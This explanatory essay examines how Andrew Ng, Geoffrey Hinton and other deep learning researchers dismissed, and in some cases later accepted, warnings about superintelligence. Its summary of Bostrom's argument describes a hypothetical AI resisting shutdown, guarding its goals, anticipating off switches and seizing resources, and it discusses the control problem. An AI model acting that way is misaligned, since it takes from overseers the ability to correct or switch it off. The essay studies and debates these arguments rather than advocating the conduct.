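# Senior deep learning researchers who dismissed warnings about superintelligence, and why some changed their minds

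## What the books argued and why deep learning researchers were asked about them

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which argued that such a machine could escape human control and end human civilisation. Two scientists, Max Tegmark in *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019), brought the warning to more readers. Several of the people most responsible for the progress of AI in those years publicly dismissed the warning. They worked on deep learning, in which many layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

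Four researchers come up repeatedly: Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Google, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, and Andrew Ng, who had worked at Stanford and Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. By 2023, large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT, were in wide use. That year Hinton and Bengio called the danger urgent, while LeCun and Ng continued to reject the warning. Here, "reversal" means a documented public change from rejecting or setting aside existential risk from AI to treating it as a serious present concern. Existential risk covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Whether someone reversed depends on what they originally rejected, and the books make several distinct claims.

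### Bostrom's argument, step by step

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, by the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), maps the book's premises and conclusions. The main conclusion on his map is that a sudden growth in machine intelligence is a serious possibility and that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of it, which is a milder claim than the newspaper version.

Bostrom starts from the premise that people can build human-level AI, meaning AI that does intellectual work across the board about as well as a person. Many sources call this "AGI", for artificial general intelligence. He describes several technical routes to it, so the failure of one would not show that human-level AI is impossible. The premise does not include a date. When asked how long it would take, Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, said that nobody knows and cited a survey of AI experts whose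 median answer put a 50% probability on human-level AI by mid-century. A person's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive is called their timeline.

The next step in the argument is self-improvement. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine as good at it as its designers could work on its own successor, which would be even better at designing AI. The statistician I. J. Good had called the result an "intelligence explosion" half a century earlier. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in only days or months, too fast for people to respond. Bostrom thought superintelligence could arrive suddenly even after decades of slow work. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), he reasoned that researchers might work their way up from the intelligence of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a village idiot, and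 then find the remaining distance to a genius trivial, because the two human brains are almost identical.

Most of the AI researchers on a panel that met at Asilomar, California, in 2009 were sceptical of this step. They did not know whether intelligence has an upper limit, whether software could skip slow learning from experience, or whether it could rewrite itself without breaking. When Khatchadourian wrote in 2015, no programmer had produced code that could substantially improve itself. But nobody could show that an intelligence explosion was impossible either. David McAllester, who headed the panel's discussion of long-term questions, said that claiming to be 99% certain that the next fifty years would be safe "feels like hubris to me".

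Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily know better than to do harm. His orthogonality thesis, which he had already set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a machine could have a great deal of it and care only about counting grains of sand. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, the machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, so it doesn't show that a bad goal is likely. To argue that, Bostrom relies on a separate observation that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than anything like human values.

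Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to stay switched on and to gain resources. An agent can help bring about a future goal only if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even though nobody gave it a wish to live. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since a later version of itself with a different goal would stop pursuing this one. In Bostrom's stock example, a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible might eliminate people because they could switch it off, and then use their atoms for more paperclips.

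Bostrom claimed only that many agents would behave this way, and he allowed for exceptions. For instance, an agent might alter its own goals to win the trust of a trading partner. The step also assumes an agent, something that pursues goals over time, so a reader who thinks that advanced AI can remain a tool will reject the argument at this step. Bostrom considered a machine that only answers questions and told Khatchadourian it was not clear this would be safer, because there might be agent-like processes inside it.

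Betz's map needs one more major premise: a superintelligence would have the means to bring the Earth's resources, including people, under its control. If that is true, the outcome depends on the control problem, which is how to ensure that an AI more capable than people does what people want and can be corrected. The two approaches are to limit what the system can do and to shape its goals. Bostrom distrusts limits, including off switches, because a system that plans better than its operators would probably anticipate them. That leaves shaping its goals, but in 2014 he wrote that no one yet knew how to find a final goal that would truly benefit humanity, or how to build a machine that had it. He feared that this would take longer than building the AI, so he thought the work on control had to come first. He also acknowledged that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong."

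Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, named *Life 3.0* after a classification of life by what it can redesign. Bacteria cannot redesign their bodies or their behaviour within a lifetime, people can change their behaviour by learning, and a third kind of life could redesign both. Tegmark describes a range of possible futures with superintelligence, some of them pleasant, and argues that the danger comes from a competent system with the wrong goals, which need not be malicious.

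Russell's addition was a diagnosis from inside the field, by the co-author of its standard textbook. In *Human Compatible* he blames the usual way of building AI, in which people write down a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let itself be switched off. If it is unsure whether its plan is good for the person, and the person judges sensibly, then leaving the person a veto is on average at least as good as going ahead. (Bengio later read this book, with consequences.)

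### Why reporters asked deep learning researchers

These arguments did not depend on deep learning. Its researchers came into the debate because their technique had started to work. In 2012, according to Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, a team of Hinton's graduate students won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and every large technology company then put money into the method. By 2015, according to Khatchadourian, Google's network misidentified 4.8% of the photographs in a common test on which people get about 5% wrong. Forecasts were, unusually, proving too cautious. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that getting a computer to describe the content of an image would take at least another twenty years of basic research, but a month later Google announced a system that wrote captions.

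Meanwhile, famous people had endorsed the warning. Elon Musk promoted Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At MIT that October, he said that with AI "we're summoning the demon". That remark arguably set off the wave of articles on AI as a threat, according to the UGA AI Institute (2015) at the University of Georgia. The physicist Stephen Hawking also warned about AI, and Bill Gates recommended Bostrom's book. None of the three was an AI researcher, so reporters looked for AI researchers to ask.

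Journalists mostly asked the researchers about Musk. For *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), Popular Science asked LeCun, Bengio and the founders of the start-up Vicarious whether companies were actively keeping AI from running amok, whether AI research was inherently dangerous, whether superintelligence was inevitable, and what they made of the comparison with nuclear weapons. A researcher could answer all of these questions without having read Bostrom's book, and could reject every concern they raised without addressing orthogonality or instrumental convergence. Musk was also the background to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, which Scientific American described as a jab at him. Khatchadourian noted at the time that the dispute was taking place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, and that both sides were being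 caricatured.

Most of the well-known dismissals of those years were short replies to a reporter's summary rather than reviews of the book. One exception was Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who had once given what he called "a little counterpoint" to a talk by Bostrom.

### Four claims inside one warning

The warning bundles together at least four claims, and a person can accept or reject each of them separately.

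1. The timeline claim: human-level AI or superintelligence may well arrive within decades.
2. The conditional claim: if people build superintelligence, it will be hard to control. This says nothing about when.
3. The claim of usefulness now: research that people can do today would make control easier later.
4. The claim of importance beside present harms: the danger deserves attention and money even though AI already causes other problems.

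Each claim drew its own objections. The Stanford emeritus professor Edward Feigenbaum told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early", since AI was "eons away". In that remark he rejected the timeline claim and, on that basis, any discussion now, but he didn't address the conditional claim. Russell answered colleagues who talked like this with a story from 1933. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from the atom as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard, irritated by the report in the next day's papers, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be badly wrong about dates, but not that they are wrong about AI.

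Etzioni likewise said that much of the disagreement was about time scale. He thought most computer scientists would see no reason why AI should not happen in a million years. He had looked into the philosophical questions himself decades before but dropped them as too remote to think about productively, so he also rejected the claim that work on them is useful now. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had taken a relaxed view of the conditional claim long before. He said people would need to keep the computer's goals in line with their own, but he was not convinced that this would be difficult. A member of Bostrom's audience at the Royal Society in 2015 accepted the conditional claim so fully that he saw little point in preparing. He objected that people can't control basic computer worms, so they should expect to work with a future AI and not necessarily contain it.

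Many researchers regarded superintelligence as a distraction from problems they could already see, such as privacy, unemployment and weapons. Bostrom worried instead that a new interest in those problems would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

The claims depend on one another. Someone who thinks superintelligent machines are a century away can reasonably doubt that today's research will apply to them, but may still think they will be very dangerous. If that person later comes to expect them within ten years, it will look to others like a change of mind about the danger, even though that view hasn't changed.

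### The open letter of January 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about superintelligence. No press attended. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes an afternoon titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom and Musk among the speakers. The institute's participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), does not include Hinton, Bengio or LeCun, and Ng is not among the people named in the group photograph.

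The meeting produced a short, mild letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signers recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial ("our AI systems must do what we want them to do") and said there were concrete directions to pursue at once. The letter does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". An accompanying document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), gives examples of such research and, towards the end, does raise the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence.

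More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that winter with the earliest signatories listed in order, and LeCun, Hinton and Bengio were eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth. Ng is not on that list or among the prominent names that the Future of Life Institute displays, but he could still be one of the more than 11,000 people who eventually signed.

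Within months of Bostrom's book, three of the four had signed a letter endorsing a version of the claim that research was useful now. Etzioni, who called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", signed it too. The letter's wording let people who feared extinction and people who thought the fear absurd agree on a research programme, so you can't infer a signer's timeline or view of the conditional claim from a signature.

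### Martin Ford's interviews

Ford's book is the best single source for those views from before the reversals. Ford, a writer on automation, interviewed 23 people between February and August 2018, nearly all for at least an hour. They included Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng, as well as Bostrom and Russell. Ford asked everyone about jobs, the path to human-level AI and risks. The publisher's team edited the transcripts, and each interviewee could then revise and expand the text. The answers are therefore positions that people were willing to stand by in print, which makes them better evidence than a remark to a reporter, though the chance to revise may also have made some answers less candid. Ford's framing was not neutral, since his introduction calls the possibility of a machine escaping control "much more futuristic and speculative" than the other dangers he raised.

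Ford also asked each person for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Five declined, and the other 18 gave years ranging from 2029, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, to 2200, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The mean was 2099 and the median 2093, and only four guesses fell before 2068. Ford called the survey very informal and pointed out that the results of most other surveys, usually with many more respondents, had clustered between 2040 and 2050. Only Kurzweil and Brooks let him attach their names to a year, so the list does not show which years, if any, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun or Ng gave.

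## Andrew Ng and the comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng's dismissal is the one from those years that people still quote, nearly always as the single line that fearing killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark called that line an eloquent statement of the "techno-skeptic position", in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. Ng's original remark was longer and conceded more than the single line, which makes it sound as if he thought the danger absurd.

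### How the remark changed between 2015 and 2018

The first known version comes from an interview that Ng, by then chief scientist at Baidu, gave to the news site Fusion in early 2015. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* preserves the full text, and the robotics site Robohub (2015) had linked to it by 27 February. Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were shipping to software that turns evil. When the interviewer asked whether forty more years of progress and faster chips would produce sentient AI, Ng answered that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had been given pretty much all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. The interviewer remarked, fairly, that this didn't answer the question.

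Ng then compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said that hundreds of years from now, when people have hopefully colonised the planet, overpopulation might be a serious problem there, with people dying of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or maybe thousands of years, but that he didn't know.

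A few weeks later, Ng gave a shorter version at a conference on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that researchers use to train neural networks. Montgomery (2023) quotes it in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, a blog post whose title implies that the remark had aged badly: "There could be a race of killer robots in the far future". This time Ng gave no number of years, and he put more emphasis on a "big difference between intelligence and sentience".

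By March 2016, when Ng spoke at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco, he had shortened the remark to the famous single sentence. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he went on to admit that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He did not object "to people starting committees to study this", but he didn't want to be on one. A year later, at Stanford, he spoke of "evil AI killer robots" and again mentioned hundreds or thousands of years, according to Lynch (2017), this time as how long AI might take to become sentient.

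In Ford's book the Mars colony is only "a century from now", but that date is part of the illustration and not a forecast about AI. Asked whether he expected human-level AI in his lifetime, Ng, who was then 42, said that he really didn't know and that there was "a good chance it'll be further out than that". He was therefore leaving open a fair chance that it would arrive within about forty years. That is much sooner than hundreds or thousands of years, and a reader who knew only the Mars line would probably not expect this from him.

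### Four premises and how they hold up

The comparison works only if the danger is remote, nobody can do anything useful about it yet, and intelligence alone won't make machines turn on people. Ng usually added that talk of killer robots distracts from lost jobs.

Ng's claim that superintelligence was remote is the part of his comparison that has aged worst. He told Ford that he could see better hardware, bigger datasets and some broad advances, but nothing that led specifically towards human-level AI. Faster computers and more data turned out to be a large part of what produced language models. Ng deserves some credit for also telling Ford that learning from unlabelled data would probably be one of the missing ingredients, since language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. Like most experts in 2018, he did not know how soon it would matter. By August 2026 Ng was disagreeing with Jensen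 Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about whether human-level AI had already arrived. According to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a summary of a long interview, Ng said it had not, because AI still could not write a PhD thesis or learn to drive in an unfamiliar environment with minutes of practice. He may well be right, but they would not be having this disagreement if human-level AI were still centuries away.

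Even in 2015, the premise that superintelligence was remote was weaker than it looked, because Ng had said he didn't know when it would arrive. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion that year on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one commenter summarized the view of MIRI, a research institute devoted to the control problem. By this account, MIRI thought that uncertainty about the date didn't justify assuming there was plenty of time, though it did not claim that superintelligence would come soon.

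One participant in the same discussion supported Ng's second premise, on a forum full of people who wanted the work done. Even after looking into the issue, the participant thought Ng's statement that he did not know how to work on the problem productively seemed accurate, in the ordinary sense of "productive". In early 2015 there were few experiments to run and no systems worth running them on. The signers of the Future of Life Institute's open letter still thought there were concrete directions, so Ng could claim at most that the matter was in dispute.

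Stuart Russell disputes this premise in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article based on *Human Compatible*. He argues that the right time to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start preparing. Russell also thinks the Mars analogy is misleading, because no one is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. A closer analogy, he says, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

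Ng's side has answers to both comparisons. An asteroid has a known mass and orbit, so engineers can work out today what it would take to deflect it. Nobody in 2019 could say what a superintelligent machine would be made of, so twenty years of preparation might go into the wrong kind of machine. In a review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that with problems of this sort it is usually best to "collect general resources and wait until one learns much more". A defender of Ng could also say that engineers will design the air supply for Mars when they design the ship, because nobody would board without it. Ordinary products mostly become safe this way, because the people who build them survive the early failures and fix the cause. Russell's concern is that the first serious failure of a superintelligent machine might not leave them the chance.

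Ng was right to distinguish intelligence from sentience, but the distinction doesn't answer Bostrom or Russell. Their arguments don't require a machine to feel anything or "turn evil", because under instrumental convergence almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Ng was answering the film version of the danger, though in his defence the Fusion interviewer had raised that version by asking about sentience. A LessWrong commenter pointed out at the time that Ng clearly rejected the Hollywood story and the idea that the danger was imminent, but had said too little to show what he thought of orthogonality, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal.

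Ng called job losses the bigger worry in 2015 and predicted in 2016 that AI would replace some jobs "in the next couple of years". At Stanford he complained that people were using the hype about evil AI to whitewash job displacement. He told Ford that job displacement was "the biggest ethical problem facing AI". It is hard to show whether talk of killer robots distracted anyone from this problem. The reporters who asked Ng about killer robots also printed his warning about jobs, and Higginbotham put it in the headline. Lawmakers also seem able to consider more than one risk at once. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, points out that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks, disinformation and major accidents.

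In 2018 Ng presented job losses as the worry that deserved attention, but he now considers that alarm overdone too. In the August 2026 interview he dismissed the "job apocalypse", arguing that AI can do perhaps 30 to 40% of many jobs and that this makes the rest of the work more valuable. He still calls individual job losses tragic.

### What waiting costs

Much of this depends on timing, which a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose it takes 20 years of work to make superintelligent machines controllable. Suppose also that the chance that the machines will have arrived rises by half a percentage point a year, reaching 10% after 20 years and continuing to rise at the same rate.

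If the work starts today, it ends in year 20, and there is a 10% chance that the machines come first. If everyone waits ten years, the work ends in year 30 and that chance rises to 15%. Suppose that machines which arrive too early bring catastrophe one time in ten. Waiting then adds half a percentage point, or one chance in 200, to the risk of catastrophe. A company might accept that added risk for a faulty product, but if the catastrophe is extinction, it is an extraordinary risk to take to save ten years of salaries.

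Waiting can still be right. Suppose ten years of ordinary progress reveal what the machines will look like, and this cuts the work from 20 years to eight. Then the late starters finish in year 18, ahead of those who started at once, and the chance of being too late falls to 9%. This example illustrates Hanson's argument, but a ten-year wait helps only if it cuts the work by more than half. Waiting would also be safe if some dependable sign always appeared at least 20 years before the machines, because people could start then and still finish in time. Ng suggested to Ford that there would be some warning when he denied that superintelligence would come out of nowhere "in a blink of an eye", any more than Mars would fill up overnight. But even a takeoff that lasted five years would give people 15 years less than the work requires.

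If the chance that human-level AI will arrive early is close to zero, nothing is lost by waiting. Ng took this position in the Fusion interview, and it was sound given his estimate of the odds. His position in 2018 is harder to defend. He then allowed that human-level AI might come in his lifetime, so his case for waiting depended on the work being nearly worthless in the meantime. His only support for this was his remark that he found the work difficult to do.

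### After ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, an open letter proposed that laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Ng and Yann LeCun opposed the pause in a recorded conversation, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. A one-sentence statement released at the end of May said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio both signed it.

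Ng answered the following week in his newsletter with *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (Ng, 2023), which no longer mentions Mars or centuries. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI "could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction". He did accept other risks, including bias, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power. He compared the fear of extinction to earlier panics over elevators, cars and recorded sound, but noted that this one had "buy-in from prominent scientists". Because he respected some of them, he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and he promised to seek out people who could explain the danger and to report back.

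This objection differs from the one Ng made in 2015, when he granted that AI might turn evil one day but said the day was too far off. In 2023 he doubted the danger itself. He had gone from rejecting the timeline claim to rejecting the conditional claim, that superintelligence would be hard to control if people built it. He may have always doubted both, and the Mars comparison may have been a quicker answer to give a reporter. Either way, the arrival of language models did not bring his views closer to Bostrom's.

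One of the people Ng talked to was Hinton, who had just left Google. They published a recording in June. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reports that both wanted AI researchers to reach a rough consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on warming. Hinton argued that while researchers disagree, everyone else can cherry-pick the opinion that suits them. They then discussed whether chatbots understand what they are saying or only reproduce statistics, and both leaned towards understanding. Hinton argued that a language model turns words into features, lets those features interact in complicated ways and predicts the next word from the result, which goes well beyond counting which words occur together. He thought this was much like what brains do.

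The two men hoped that settling such technical questions would bring the field closer to agreement on risk. Their own conversation is some evidence against that, because they still disagreed about extinction after agreeing about understanding, one of the most contested questions of the year.

Ng reported back at Halloween in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (Ng, 2023). The people he had consulted worried that someone might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI might inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that they amounted to "it could happen", and that he couldn't disprove them, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe everyone out. He also thought the fear was doing harm. High school students taking courses from Kira Learning,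 a company in his investment portfolio, had said they were apprehensive about AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction.

The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Few of those who warn of extinction can describe the particular events that would lead to it, and their usual reply, that nobody can predict the moves of a cleverer opponent, would excuse any amount of vagueness. But Bostrom's and Russell's arguments have definite steps that a critic can dispute. Ng doesn't discuss instrumental convergence in his letter or say whether anyone he consulted raised it.

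According to Constantin, Ng gave a figure that December in a statement to a forum at the US Senate. He thought AI had about a one-in-10-million chance of wiping out humanity within a century. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 lives in a hundred years, leaving out future generations. Anyone who believes the figure should spend almost nothing on the problem. But it is hard to believe, because it means being 99.99999% sure that AI won't cause extinction, and two months earlier Ng had called the arguments too vague to evaluate. If an argument is too vague to evaluate, that is a reason to be unsure about its conclusion, not almost certain that it is false. David McAllester, from the 2009 Asilomar panel, had thought that even 99% certainty about the next fifty years was hubris.

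### The charge that companies profit from fear

By then Ng had also begun to say why he thought others were spreading the warning. In late October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023) reports his argument that this fear would lead governments to require licences for AI, which would crush innovation. But when asked about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and his former student at Stanford, Ng said he did not want to talk about Altman specifically "because I can't read his mind" (Fortune, 2023).

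Hinton replied on Twitter that Ng was calling the extinction risk a big-tech conspiracy. As evidence against a conspiracy, he said that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. This is good evidence, but slightly less clear-cut than it looked, because Hinton later said in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* that he had left for several reasons, one being that he was 75 and had decided to retire then anyway. His reply also didn't quite address Ng's claim. Ng's Halloween letter said that many of the worried people were sincere and that others had a financial incentive, so one sincere former employee doesn't contradict it.

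Elon Musk's reply was more useful for policy. He wrote that the risk was giant computer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage". If so, a government could regulate the clusters and leave start-ups alone. Ng told the Senate forum that large companies hype fear in order to "pull up the ladder" behind them. Whether a given law keeps smaller competitors out depends on the size at which it starts to apply, which anyone can look up without guessing at motives.

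A year later, Ng described the incentives for warning about AI at length in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024). Warnings let companies burden their competitors with rules. They also let founders excite investors, since a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. People who get attention for mild warnings make stronger ones, then feel bound to stay consistent. All of this is plausible, but Ng conceded at the end that any specific person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight.

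He was right to concede it, because the same test applies to him. Ng founded AI Fund, which builds AI start-ups, and such firms do better when powerful models are free and rules are light. He openly favours open source. Among the largest companies, too, positions on both sides match the companies' interests. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) carries a Guardian report from a conference that September, where the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, repeated his call for a slowdown. Nvidia's Huang, whose company sells the chips AI developers use, told developers to run as fast as they could.

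Critics still make this charge. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the extinction story one that the AI industry itself has imposed. There is some support for this view. Fortune (2026) observed that fear had turned out to be "pretty effective marketing", just after Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. But voters don't seem won over. In an NBC News poll that March, 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, and only the Democratic Party and Iran rated worse. The poll doesn't refute Ng, whose list of incentives was mostly about investors and lawmakers, but it would be strange to keep trying to sell AI through fear with those numbers.

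Commercial motives may explain why some executives repeat the warning, and perhaps how loudly, but they can't explain where the argument came from. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion half a century before any company had a language model to protect, and Bostrom's book came out more than eight years before ChatGPT. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, seem right to accept that the executives who now call for a slowdown may be serving themselves, while arguing that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

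### Ng's position in 2026

In March 2026 Ng wrote that he respected the honesty of people sincerely worried about extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. His letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), cites a British group's study of messages meant to raise alarm about AI. The study found that talk of extinction had largely failed to move the public, and Ng took this as a victory, writing that "our community beat it back". It was a victory in public relations, since how well a message polls has no bearing on whether it is true.

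Ng also backed a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development, and he warned that AI could be held back like nuclear power, which he says oil companies stifled by spreading fear. Russell had drawn the opposite lesson from nuclear power in 2019. He argued that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima crippled the industry, so engineers who care about its benefits should worry about safety first. The oil companies and the accidents could both have hurt the industry.

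In his most recent statement, on 17 September 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. Nine days before, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in a post that accused the company of gambling with people's lives and drew 150 million views. Constantin, whose publication had investigated the wave of similar posts that followed, reported that it had found imitation but no coordination. Ng is not on record as having changed his mind.

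## Geoffrey Hinton, who shortened his timeline and left Google

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton agreed with a central part of Bostrom's argument in front of a reporter, a few minutes after talking to Bostrom. This is missing from the usual story, in which the man who made deep learning work saw what it had become and took fright. In 2023 he mainly changed his timeline, along with a belief about brains that he had held for almost fifty years.

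### What Hinton said in 2015

Hinton gave the keynote talk at the Royal Society meeting in London where Bostrom also spoke. Bostrom complained that day that some people think control is probably hopeless, others think the problem will solve itself, and both camps take this as a reason to make no effort. As the meeting wound down, Khatchadourian found the two men talking. Hinton said that he did not expect AI for decades, "No sooner than 2070", and that he was in the camp that is hopeless. But when Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

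Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control its parents. A baby can control its mother, he said, because biology has prepared her for it, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

So in 2015 Hinton rejected the timeline claim but accepted the conditional claim about control. A casual remark is weak evidence, but he kept using the same comparison for the next ten years, so he seems to have meant it. He had also signed the Future of Life Institute's letter that January, though he presumably did not expect much from the research it called for, since he put himself in the hopeless camp.

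### What he told Ford in 2018

Hinton gave much fuller answers in his interview with Ford, which Packt Publishing printed with the others. Asked whether human-level AI was feasible, he said "Oh, yes". He expected it to arrive unevenly, with networks far better than people at interpreting medical images but still a lot worse at reasoning about them. He thought general reasoning would take quite a long time. He knew that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, hoped to build the kind of general system he doubted, and he attributed their disagreement to "different predictions about the future".

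Ford pressed Hinton for a date by asking when a machine would pass a two-hour Turing test, conversing so well that the other party can't tell it from a person. Hinton thought there was a reasonable probability of it happening in 10 to 100 years, but only a very small one before the end of the next decade. He also saw a big probability of something else wiping out humanity first. He named nuclear war and a virus, made by a disgruntled graduate student in a biology laboratory, that is very contagious, very lethal and slow to show symptoms. He said people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems".

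That is the closest Hinton came to dismissing the warning, and it disputes the fourth claim, that the danger deserves attention alongside other problems. He ranked AI below other ways humanity could die out, whereas most of his colleagues ranked it below bias or unemployment. He described the other two as "much bigger than AI", but he still counted AI as a threat. He did not take back in the interview what he had said about control.

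His attitude to the timeline is harder to determine, because 10 to 100 years is such a wide range. If one spreads the probability evenly over it, which Hinton did not do, a machine has about a one-in-nine chance of passing the test between 2028 and 2038, which is high for something people should not worry about. He evidently didn't treat the near end of his range as a serious possibility.

Hinton described to Ford the training method that would prove him wrong. A network learns to predict the next word of a text, and because the text already contains the right answer, nobody needs to label anything. Bengio had applied the idea to real text decades before, and large language models learn mostly this way. Hinton knew the method as well as anyone, but he did not foresee how capable the models trained with it would become.

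### When he changed his mind

Hinton has given several accounts of what moved him. They fit together, though they don't all point to the same month.

The first was that PaLM, a big Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. Hinton gave this answer when Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, asked him what had changed, and he said, "That shocked me." Explaining a joke is a fair test of understanding, since the explanation has to supply whatever the joke leaves out. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, and Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, a summary of his New York Times interview, also dates the start of his worry to 2022.

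ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, and Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used it. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, Rothman (2023) writes that Fox News asked Hinton for an interview. Hinton, who enjoys sending rude one-line replies, came up with "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT first answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it explained that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Although it had needed the hint, Hinton was astonished, after decades of working with networks that, in his words, couldn't do anything better than a child could.

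The remaining account is about hardware. In October 2023 Hinton said on a panel on intelligence, recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, that he had had "an epiphany" that spring while thinking about how to run neural networks on much less energy. An ordinary digital computer uses a lot of power to make every component behave exactly like a 0 or a 1. Analog hardware would relax this requirement and let a connection's strength be a physical property, such as how well a component conducts electricity. This could save a huge amount of energy, but no two components are quite alike, so whatever one machine learns works only on that machine. Brains have the same drawback, which Hinton noticed while trying to make computers more like them.

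He concluded that existing digital systems were probably "just a better form of intelligence". He told the panel that for fifty years he had assumed that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but that he no longer really believed this.

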